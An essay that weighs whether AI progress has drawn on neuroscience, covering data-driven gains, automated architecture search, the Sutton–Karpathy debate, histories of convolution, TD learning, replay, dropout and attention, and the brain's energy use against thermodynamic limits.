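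Many of the improvements counted as "algorithmic progress" have nothing to do with a network's design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They measured how much less computation each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Builders of recent collections start from the whole web and train a filter to predict which text will improve a model.

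Neither neuroscience nor a formal theory of intelligence offers much guidance on how to filter web pages. But this evidence doesn't justify dismissing design. The largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from messier text. Patel and Han also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Without those designs, training might have become unstable or run out of memory.

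Karpathy's attempt to modernise Yann LeCun's 1989 neural network for recognising handwritten digits suggests that algorithms, data and training time depend on each other. He halved the network's error by applying 33 years of improvements in algorithms. To reduce it further, he had to enlarge the training set tenfold and train for much longer.

None of this refutes the case for scale and experiment. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to try out ideas. But the evidence does rule out the claim that ideas are unnecessary, since someone or something has to propose the changes that laboratories test.

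### Letting machines propose the designs

If researchers can judge designs by experiment, a computer might also generate the candidates. In automated architecture search, a program proposes a network, trains a small version, measures its performance and uses the result to choose what to try next. This should appeal to advocates of scale, because it lets more computation improve even the search for ideas.

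Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, had a team of language-model agents design model architectures. The agents read earlier research, wrote code for new designs and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, 106 of their designs outperformed the human-designed starting point. All were forms of linear attention, which takes less computation than the operation a transformer normally uses to combine information. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons between positions in ordinary attention, but only doubles the computation in linear attention. The best designs relied heavily on familiar components such as convolutions and gates, which control how much of a signal passes through.

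In a narrower search, *Jet-Nemotron* (2025), researchers at Nvidia started with a trained transformer and found that only a few of its layers needed full attention. They replaced it in the other layers with operations that need less computation. The new model matched the accuracy of leading models of similar size and generated text up to about 50 times faster.

Both searches produced what look like transformers with parts that need less computation, not anything much like a brain. But both began close to the transformer and rewarded accuracy or speed on current chips, so they were very unlikely to find a radically different design. They are evidence that transformers can be improved, but almost no evidence about whether a brain-like design would be better. McCaleb's worry about a local optimum applies as much to an automated search as to a human one if the program can take only small steps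 from what already works.

By 2026 AI systems were contributing to research on a much larger scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase is probably due to AI doing the research. Outsiders can't tell which ideas were responsible, or whether any resemble something in a brain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

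### Sutton against the language models

Many engineers who train language models regard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as their founding text, but Sutton is less sure that they have followed it. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo.

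Sutton mainly objects that a language model learns from records of what people said or did. It learns what a person would say next, which in his view is different from learning what will happen in the world. An animal acts, sees the consequences and adjusts, whereas a language model's weights stay the same in use, even when something unexpected happens. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too big for any training set to cover. For example, a new employee has to learn the habits of particular clients, and nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

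Patel objected that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, so they can evidently pursue a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. Patel then asked why a language model couldn't at least serve as a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why it couldn't, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice.

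They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel pointed out that an Arctic hunter can't work out from scratch how to catch a seal and prepare it safely, and has to imitate elders who know. Sutton considers such imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that humans share with other animals. "If we understood a squirrel," he said, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Zador and colleagues expect much the same.

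Karpathy (2025) answered a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He accepted that people shape language models at every stage, from the training text to the tasks used in reinforcement learning. But he doubted that anyone could build the alternative, a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. He argued that AlphaZero doesn't prove such an algorithm exists, because Go is a simple, closed world, and that animals don't either, because they don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to begin with random muscle movements, as a reinforcement learner does.

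On Karpathy's account, evolution gives an animal its starting point. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on internet text, which is a practical way to give it enough structure to learn from rewards later. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution". It produces a "ghost" rather than an animal, an imperfect imitation of the people who wrote the text. He thinks engineers might make ghosts more like animals over time, or ghosts might remain permanently different from animals and still be very useful, as aeroplanes are different from birds.

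In his later interview with Karpathy, Patel pointed out a difference between evolution and pretraining. A genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so evolution must pass on mainly a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy agreed about the genome, but replied that pretraining also creates circuits that let a model pick up new patterns from the text it is given. He suspects that the stored knowledge gets in the way, and would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

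The zebra example is good evidence about running but weaker evidence about the abilities that AGI most obviously needs, since no animal is born ready to practise law or repair an engine. Karpathy's engineering argument could still hold if he were wrong about zebras. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel makes the practical case for training on human text by comparing it to fossil fuel, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuel is finite, but an industrial society could hardly have gone from water wheels to solar panels without it. Similarly, reinforcement learning from scratch would not have produced a model that wins olympiad medals, because an untrained network almost never produces a correct proof to learn from.

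Results since then favour Patel and Karpathy on whether language models are a workable starting point. Sutton could set aside the new proofs because he had already treated mathematics as an exception. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to set aside because a player has to work out the rules by trying things and watching what happens. But Sutton's complaint about fixed weights still stands. A model can adapt during a session by using the record of what has happened so far, but this doesn't change its weights. It is still an open question whether longer records and better notes can replace lasting changes to the weights, and whether machines need to learn from as little experience as animals do.

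Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the alternative. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder say they want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. He now calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. Training on the internet let them use enormous computation, but the internet is finite, and he expects their dependence on it to limit them.

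### What Sutton's lesson leaves open

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered, such as Go strategy or the properties of the vocal tract, and to building in "how we think we think". He wants designers to build in methods of discovery, whether or not those methods come from animals. People often cite the essay as a reason to ignore the brain, but Sutton's own research programme shows that this is a misreading. He argues against language models, for example, on the grounds that psychologists find prediction and trial-and-error learning throughout the animal kingdom but nothing like training on examples of correct behaviour.

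Sutton's argument is therefore a stronger objection to some plans for copying the brain than to others. Byrnes and Hawkins each hope to find a general learning algorithm in the cortex, and the argument doesn't count against that if the algorithm improves with more computation. It applies more to Yamakawa's plan, because designers who have to guess what a brain region does may build in their own ideas about thinking.

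Sutton told Sequoia Capital that his lesson doesn't rule out "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. A laboratory can test a borrowed mechanism by adding it to models of several sizes and comparing each with an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. If the advantage holds or grows as the models get larger, the mechanism is worth keeping, wherever it came from. If the advantage shrinks towards zero, the mechanism probably provides something that larger models would have learned without it.

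## Did AI's successful ideas come from the brain?

AI researchers have borrowed from the brain since the 1940s, so the debate over whether it is a useful guide is partly about history. Zador and colleagues write that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers were only loosely inspired by the brain, and that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience.

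Neuroscience's earliest influence on AI is undisputed. McCulloch and Pitts devised their simplified neuron to describe the human nervous system and, according to Quanta Magazine, accidentally laid the foundation for AI. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added a way for networks of such neurons to learn from corrections. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter also credits neuroscience with the idea that learning changes the strength of synapses. Speakers at a National Academies workshop traced the brain's influence from the perceptron to convolutional networks. Historians of the field start to disagree about its influence after that point.

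Some of the disagreement is over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, so they would credit neuroscience with an idea that came from watching dogs learn, even if nobody had looked at a neuron. Claims that an idea came from neuroscience can also be factually wrong. The biological discovery may have come after the invention, or the inventors may have got the idea elsewhere. And even if they did copy the brain, the method may have worked for reasons unrelated to the resemblance.

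### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image by applying a filter, a small set of weights, to one patch after another. For example, the filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the first of three neighbouring brightness values from the third. Along a row of pixels with values 2, 2, 2, 9, 9 it gives 0, 7, 7, so it responds where dark meets light. Each layer has many filters, and later layers detect combinations of the patterns detected by earlier layers, such as corners and then whole shapes. Many networks also merge neighbouring responses, a step called pooling, so that a small shift of the object makes little difference.

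The biology came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded to a particular angle, but over a range of places. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

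Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer in Japan, built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a network he published in 1980. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect patterns, with layers of "C-cells", which tolerate changes in position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Karpathy later modernised this 1989 network.

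LeCun's network was easier to train because its units shared weights, which left fewer numbers to learn. The first layer has 768 units, each with 25 learned weights for a patch of five by five pixels and a learned bias. If every unit learned separately, the layer would have 19,968 numbers to learn. But the units use only 12 different filters, each repeated across the image, so the layer has 300 shared weights and 768 biases, or 1,068 numbers. A pen stroke in one corner of an image helps to train the same filter as a stroke in the middle.

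Gershman points out that the assumption that filters are identical at every position contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. In their 1959 paper, simple cells responded to areas of the visual field that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Some areas had a long, narrow centre with a flank on each side, while others had only two regions side by side. Thirty-six cells responded to one eye only and nine to either eye. In 1974 they added that these areas grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze. Fukushima and almost everyone who followed him left out this variation.

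Some of that variation is less of a problem than Gershman suggests. A convolutional layer has many filters, so cells with different shapes could correspond to different filters, with the whole set repeating at every position. The growth in size away from the centre of gaze is harder to reconcile with convolution, because it means the filters themselves depend on position. Neuroscientists also know of no mechanism that would keep synapses in distant parts of the cortex at identical strengths. LeCun's group credited weight sharing to earlier neural-network research by David Rumelhart and colleagues.

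Fukushima took the small patches, the alternating layers and the hierarchy from Hubel and Wiesel, but he departed from their findings by repeating the same filters at every position. Requiring biological plausibility would have ruled out this repetition, which was the most useful part of the design.

Even the structure that convolutional networks borrowed from the cat's visual cortex turned out to be replaceable. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. They matched the best convolutional networks once researchers trained them on enough images, which suggests that the borrowed structure had been partly a substitute for data.

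Normalisation, like convolution, is a feature of vision networks that people trace to the brain, including Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In the cortex, normalisation means that the activity of neighbouring cells scales down a cell's response. Hassabis and colleagues say that recordings from the visual cortex "directly inspired" this operation in artificial networks. That is fair for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. Its designers compared their normalisation step to inhibition between real neurons and reported that it cut the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. Two years later, researchers at Oxford found that the step used memory and time without improving their deeper networks, and left it out. Today's networks do normalise their activity, but the inventors of batch normalisation, which made this standard, justified it in 2015 with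 a statistical argument about stable training.

### Temporal-difference learning

A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 20. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with such delays by learning from changes in its own predictions, without waiting for the final result. For each situation *s*, the program keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the reward still to come. When *s* leads to a reward *r* and a new situation *s*′, the program updates its estimate:

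*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the program's current prediction and its previous one. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a dog has learned that a light means food, and the light has a value of 0.8. An experimenter now sounds a bell before the light and gives no food. The bell starts with a value of 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the prediction error when the light comes on is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, and the bell's value rises to 0.072 even though food has never followed it.

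Real animals learn this way too, and psychologists call it second-order conditioning. The leading mathematical model of conditioning in the 1970s, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, couldn't explain it because the model compared an animal's prediction only with the reward that arrived. Hassabis and colleagues single out this effect when they describe the development of TD learning as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning.

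Sutton had studied psychology before turning to computer science, and he and Andrew Barto wrote about conditioning throughout the 1980s. Gershman accepts the connection to psychology but doubts that the animal experiments led them to TD learning. Their 1981 and 1990 papers tried to explain largely the same experiments, but only the 1990 paper uses TD learning, whose logic Sutton had worked out a few years earlier. Gershman argues that if the data had strongly inspired the algorithm, one would expect it to have appeared by 1981. Between the two papers, Sutton and Barto gained a clearer understanding of the engineering problem.

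This shows that the experiments weren't sufficient, but they may still have been useful. An unexplained result can keep researchers working on a problem until someone solves it, and they can use it to check the solution. But engineers could find the central idea without studying animals. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of a later one, and he did not appeal to animal learning.

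Any inspiration TD learning took from animals came through psychology. Evidence that dopamine-releasing cells signal something like the prediction error came only in the 1990s, too late to have inspired the algorithm. This matters when deciding what kind of neuroscience to fund, because TD learning is one of the best examples of AI's debt to biology, and discovering it didn't require recording from neurons.

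### Replay and dropout

The DeepMind program that learned 49 arcade games relied on experience replay. It kept the most recent million steps of play in memory and, after every four new steps, trained on 32 stored ones drawn at random, so it used each step about eight times on average. Drawing at random also broke up long runs of nearly identical screens, which would otherwise have made training unstable.

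Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of animal memory "directly inspired" this technique. According to the best-known of these theories, the hippocampus stores a new event after a single exposure, then replays it during sleep and rest so that the neocortex can learn it slowly without overwriting existing knowledge.

Earlier papers make experience replay's debt to neuroscience look less direct. Long-Ji Lin introduced the technique in 1992 to help programs learn more from limited experience, two years before the most famous recordings of replay in sleeping rats. DeepMind's first paper on its game-playing program, in 2013, credited Lin. The 2015 version called replay biologically inspired and cited research on the hippocampus. By then Hassabis and Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus, were among the authors. They may have had this research in mind all along, and it may have given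 the company confidence in an old technique that few people were using. If so, neuroscience supported the choice of a technique that had come from engineering.

Comparisons with the brain can misdescribe the AI method, as happened with one refinement of replay. Hassabis and colleagues write that the program learned better when it gave priority to highly rewarding events, as the hippocampus seems to. But the 2015 method they cite ranks events by the size of the prediction error, whether positive or negative. An unexpected loss gets as much priority as an equally unexpected gain, and a large reward that the program fully expected gets very little.

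Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, is a way to stop a network from memorising its training data. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the units in a layer. Since any of the other units may be off, each unit has to learn something that is useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stay on, and the program halves their outgoing weights because twice as many units are now active. A layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of active units, and the final network behaves roughly like an average of the networks they form.

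Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout to the randomness with which real neurons fire. The 2012 paper instead compares it to a theory that sexual reproduction is useful because it breaks up sets of genes that work only together. Hinton has also said that the idea came to him at his bank, where the tellers kept changing, presumably so that they couldn't conspire to commit fraud. But in a 2012 lecture he connected dropout with the random pulses of cortical neurons. All of these may have played a part. Since the inventor himself gives several origins for the idea, a historian can hardly establish how much credit belongs to the brain.

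### Attention and the transformer

People look at a scene by moving their eyes and attention from one part to another. Around 2010, AI researchers began to build networks that likewise took a series of "glimpses" of an image and chose where to look next. Hassabis and colleagues name the primate visual system as an inspiration for these networks, and so do the original papers. A network that examines a few small patches also needs less computation for a large image than one that processes every pixel.

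The kind of attention that led to today's language models came from work on machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation programs that squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked poorly for long sentences. They let the program go back to the original sentence for each word it produced and weight the original words by relevance. Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, where he had looked back and forth between the two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" near the end of the project. Hassabis and colleagues link this work to research on how people direct attention to the contents of memory. Bahdanau's recollection is evidence that the idea drew on ordinary human behaviour, but not that it drew on any finding in neuroscience.

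In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer almost entirely out of this operation. For every position in a text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at one position matches the key at each position, then turns the scores into proportions:

proportion for position *i* = e^(*score*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*score*ⱼ).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then mixes the values in those proportions. This only loosely resembles human attention. People attend to a few things because they can't process everything at once, whereas a transformer compares every position with every other and can do so simultaneously.

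The designers of the transformer wanted to get rid of recurrence, one of its predecessors' more brain-like features. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward what it has read in its changing internal activity. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that brains also keep track of time and recent events through the internal dynamics of recurrent circuits, along with brief changes in synapses. A transformer instead labels each word with its position, such as first or second.

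Recurrent networks are hard to train with backpropagation because the error signal has to travel back through every step. If the signal shrinks by 10% at each step, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a recurrent network, the LSTM, to reduce this problem. Hassabis and colleagues see "close parallels" between LSTMs and earlier networks inspired by neuroscience, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from the mathematics of the shrinking signal. With the transformer, the most successful architecture in AI, engineers gained by moving away from the brain. It avoids the long chain of steps and can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips.

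As a defender of neuroscience could point out, the transformer is still a neural network, and attention reached it through several generations of earlier designs. But "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) justifies the design by its speed and the quality of its translations, and draws on no discoveries from neuroscience.

### Ideas that looked promising in 2017

After an AI technique succeeds, it's easy to find something in the brain that resembles it. The review by Hassabis and colleagues is useful here because it was published in July 2017, a month after the transformer paper, when nobody knew how important transformers would become. It named several brain-inspired techniques as promising, and although it wasn't a formal forecast, we can now compare those choices with almost a decade of results.

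Attention was on the list and became central, though in a form that owed little to the visual system. Elastic weight consolidation was on it too. This method addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task overwrites what it learned for the first. Studies of mice had found that some synapses grow larger during learning and stay that way for months, and that the animals forget the task if experimenters reverse the growth. The artificial version adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

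(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)².

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value a weight had after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. The penalty works like a spring that holds important weights in place and leaves unimportant ones free to move.

The review also praised the differentiable neural computer, a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory. Its design follows a psychological theory that divides human working memory into a central controller and several stores. The system learned to find the shortest route on an underground map, which ordinary LSTMs couldn't do. Another technique on the list, episodic control, stores individual successes and repeats whatever worked in the most similar past situation. Early in training, it learned games much faster than other methods.

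All of these worked in the experiments that introduced them. As far as AI companies have disclosed, only attention has become a standard part of large language models. One success in about four is not obviously a bad rate for research ideas, and nobody has compiled a matching list of ideas from mathematics or engineering in 2017. The notes that language-model agents now keep in files resemble the neural computer's separate memory, but a resemblance noticed only afterwards is poor evidence that the idea came from there, since a programmer could have thought of giving an agent a notebook without reading any psychology.

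### What citations can reveal

A historian can also trace influence through citations, rather than judging cases one by one. Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, followed citations between the two fields in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found a connection that is growing but still narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

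The finding about classical concepts fits the individual histories well. The discovery of simple and complex cells dates from around 1960, and the main facts of conditioning were known even earlier. If AI researchers mostly cite ideas of that age, the large recent investment in recording from brains has yet to help them.

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists two published replies to Duarte. One argues that the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers amounts to a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. The number of papers measures activity, and it can grow while influence shrinks. If brain-inspired papers rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a year while all AI papers rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the brain-inspired share would fall from 10% to 5%. The LSTM also shows that a design can parallel the brain without having been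 derived from it.

The other reply, which is a better objection, is that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, so we should trace the people who carried ideas between the fields. Researchers rarely cite what they learned as students, and they stop citing the source of an idea once it is common knowledge. Many leading AI researchers did train in psychology or neuroscience. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, Sutton's was in psychology, and Hassabis wrote a doctoral thesis on memory before co-founding DeepMind. But they also knew a great deal of mathematics and computing. Their careers show that they had the opportunity to borrow ideas from the brain, but a historian would still need letters, notebooks or early drafts to show that they did.

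Ideas have continued to flow from AI to neuroscience. Fontaine (2025) reports in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* that the two fields are still growing together, despite industry's dominance of large-scale AI. The study follows the spread of AI within neuroscience, so it fits Gershman's view that ideas move mainly from AI to neuroscience, but it can't measure neuroscience's influence on AI.

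David Sussillo has worked in both fields, as a computational neuroscientist who holds a position at Stanford and spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, describes two fields that began together and then diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term. The long-term claim is compatible with Duarte's findings, since a field can contribute little for decades and then make an important discovery. But the claim is also very hard to disprove, because it sets no date and doesn't specify which secrets.

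### What would settle the question

Histories of AI leave out most of the failures. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026) points out that people hear about the brain-inspired ideas that worked, because researchers publish them or companies profit from them, but not about the rest. In the toy model of a search, a constraint helped only if it kept a larger share of the good designs than of all designs. Likewise, the brain has been a better source of ideas than others only if it supplied a larger share of AI's successes than of everything researchers tried. Historians have measured neither share.

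A second difficulty, according to the same essay, is that even a simple model takes long hours of debugging and adjustment before it works. When a brain-inspired model succeeds, it is often extremely hard to tell whether the inspiration or some choice made along the way was responsible. Ablation, or removing one part of a system to measure what it contributed, can help. The Oxford researchers did roughly that with AlexNet's normalisation step. But ablation can only show whether a feature is useful, not whether the idea for it came from the brain.

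A good record in the past wouldn't guarantee more successes either. Hassabis and colleagues expected new tools for imaging and altering brain cells to give AI researchers much more to work with. The clearest borrowings so far used coarse facts, such as that the brain has layers or how animals learn from signals. This history is compatible with two possibilities. Researchers may have already found most of the ideas visible at that level, and finer detail will prove less useful, or the finer detail may contain the better ideas, which researchers lacked the instruments to see.

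These examples also provide very little evidence about biology as a requirement. Fukushima, Sutton and the DeepMind researchers were free to drop any biological fact that got in their way, and they did. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested to its directors that they limit its computing to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs. The directors didn't do this, so the institute never became a test of what researchers would invent under a real biological constraint.

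A fair test of whether biology is a good source of ideas for AI would have to choose the ideas before anyone knew the results. Neuroscientists could publish a list of mechanisms that no one has tried in AI, and mathematicians and engineers could publish their own lists. Teams would then build each idea at several model sizes, with the same computing budget and amount of tuning, and report every failure. This would once have been too expensive, but AI agents can now run thousands of such experiments. The agents' training data includes a great deal of neuroscience, so agents told to ignore the brain might still draw on it. The organisers would therefore need to fix the lists in advance and hide each idea's origin from whoever builds it. If the ideas from neuroscience succeeded more often than the others, and kept their advantage in larger models, AI laboratories would have a reason to look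 to neuroscience first.

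## How close is the brain to the best possible design?

If evolution has already brought brains close to a limit set by physics or mathematics, that would be a reason to copy them, because an engineer would gain little by looking elsewhere. If brains are far from any such limit, better designs exist and may be worth looking for. How close brains are could differ for energy, speed, size and the quality of the algorithm, and these don't matter equally to an engineer.

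### The least energy a computation can use

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that some steps in computing have a minimum energy cost. Erasing a bit means forcing it into one particular state, whichever of its two states it was in before. That halves the number of states the device could be in. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder that disappears inside the device has to reappear outside it, as heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is

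*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calculates that 20 watts could pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Brains do far less than Landauer's limit would allow. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 pulses a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. At 20 watts, each event uses between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 7 million to 700 million times Landauer's limit. Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes on housekeeping such as making proteins, but leaving that out changes the result by less than a factor of two.

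Other estimates put the gap in the millions. *Brain activity and cognition* cites research on blowflies, whose visual cells use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of information, roughly 17 million times the limit. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* finds that neurons in the human cortex fall short of ideal efficiency by a factor of 10⁸.

These figures exaggerate the gap if a synaptic event does more than erase one bit. Each event might, for example, be equivalent to multiplying two 8-bit numbers. According to an analysis Carlsmith cites, the most efficient current digital design erases 512 bits to do this. On that assumption, the brain would be 13,000 to 1.3 million times above the limit.

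Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach a very different result, estimating that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the same calculation. It multiplies 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second by 128 erased bits per operation and by the minimum energy per bit to get 2.37 watts, and compares this with actual use of about 3 watts. But the number of operations comes from a theory based on simulated neurons arranged in spheres, and is over 6,000 times Carlsmith's highest count of synaptic events. With 10¹⁵ operations a second instead, the minimum falls to 0.0004 watts, and the brain's actual use is about 8,000 times that.

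### Cannell's higher floor

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, argued in 2022 that Landauer's formula greatly underestimates the minimum energy any practical computer needs. He later used this argument against the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that improved its own hardware might have enormous room to do so.

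Cannell's argument starts from the energy needed to store a bit reliably. A device holds a bit in place with an energy barrier, and random heat sometimes knocks the bit over it. For a barrier of height *E*, the chance of such an error is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). A barrier of *kT* ln 2 leaves the bit wrong half the time, while one of 40 *kT* reduces the chance to about 4 in 10¹⁸. An ordinary computer loses the whole barrier energy whenever it erases a bit, so Cannell estimates that a reliable erasure takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), some 50 times Landauer's limit. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a similar figure, tens of *kT* per bit, for ambitious but realistic future electronics.

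Cannell also treats a synapse as an analogue device, which represents a number by an amount of something, such as electric charge. The random variation in a count of *N* charged particles is about √*N*, so telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and all the brain's synapses would need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell estimates that sending signals along about a million kilometres of nerve fibre takes another watt. These figures put the minimum power for the brain's work at one or two watts, which is within roughly a factor of ten or twenty of what the brain uses. Cannell concludes that energy-efficient AGI will have to become more like the brain.

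*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three steps. A device needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit reliably, but it can recover much of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and a digital multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's 6,000. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so wiring has no minimum energy use; a hard drive drifting through space, for example, uses no energy to carry its data any distance.

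Cannell replied that the claim was only about conventional computers, which, like brains, discard the energy in their bits and lose energy in their wires, and accepted that he should have said so more consistently. Both sides therefore agree that physics allows something much better than a brain, but they disagree about whether anyone can build it. Cannell considers optical connections too bulky for the short distances inside a chip, and superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. According to the rebuttal, some superconductors already work at liquid-nitrogen temperature, and future inventors may find other ways.

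The energy needed for reliable erasure also depends on the procedure. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) find in *Refining Landauer's Stack* that reliable erasure uses far more energy than Landauer's limit when the procedure is time-symmetric, meaning that the sequence of changes an engineer applies to the device would be the same if run backwards. An engineer would need a time-asymmetric procedure to get close to the limit, and would have to count the energy used by the circuits that control it. This gives some support to Cannell's pessimism about what is practical, but it doesn't support a claim that physics forbids improvement.

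Even if Cannell is right about the floor, other designs might also come close to it. The brain could perform its own operations efficiently without those operations being necessary for thinking.

### Brains against current chips

Comparisons of the brain's energy efficiency with that of current hardware depend heavily on what researchers count as an operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule as a fair figure for AI hardware in 2026, and estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would make it about 40,000 times more efficient than that hardware. If each of Carlsmith's synaptic events counts as one operation, the brain performs between 0.5 and 50 times as many operations per joule as the hardware.

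*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and language models use per word. A person whose brain uses 20 watts and who speaks 200 words a minute uses 6 joules per word. Language models running on recent Nvidia chips use less. A word is a crude unit of thought, and the speaker's brain is also seeing, listening and keeping the body alive. Still, this result contradicts the common belief that brains always use far less energy for the same work.

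The chips achieve this by serving many users at once. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text, but one fetch can serve everyone waiting. Suppose fetching the weights takes 50 joules and the remaining work takes 1 joule per user. Producing the text then takes 51 joules for a single user, but only 1.5 joules each for 100 users. A brain is efficient without sharing energy across users, because its synapses both store information and process signals.

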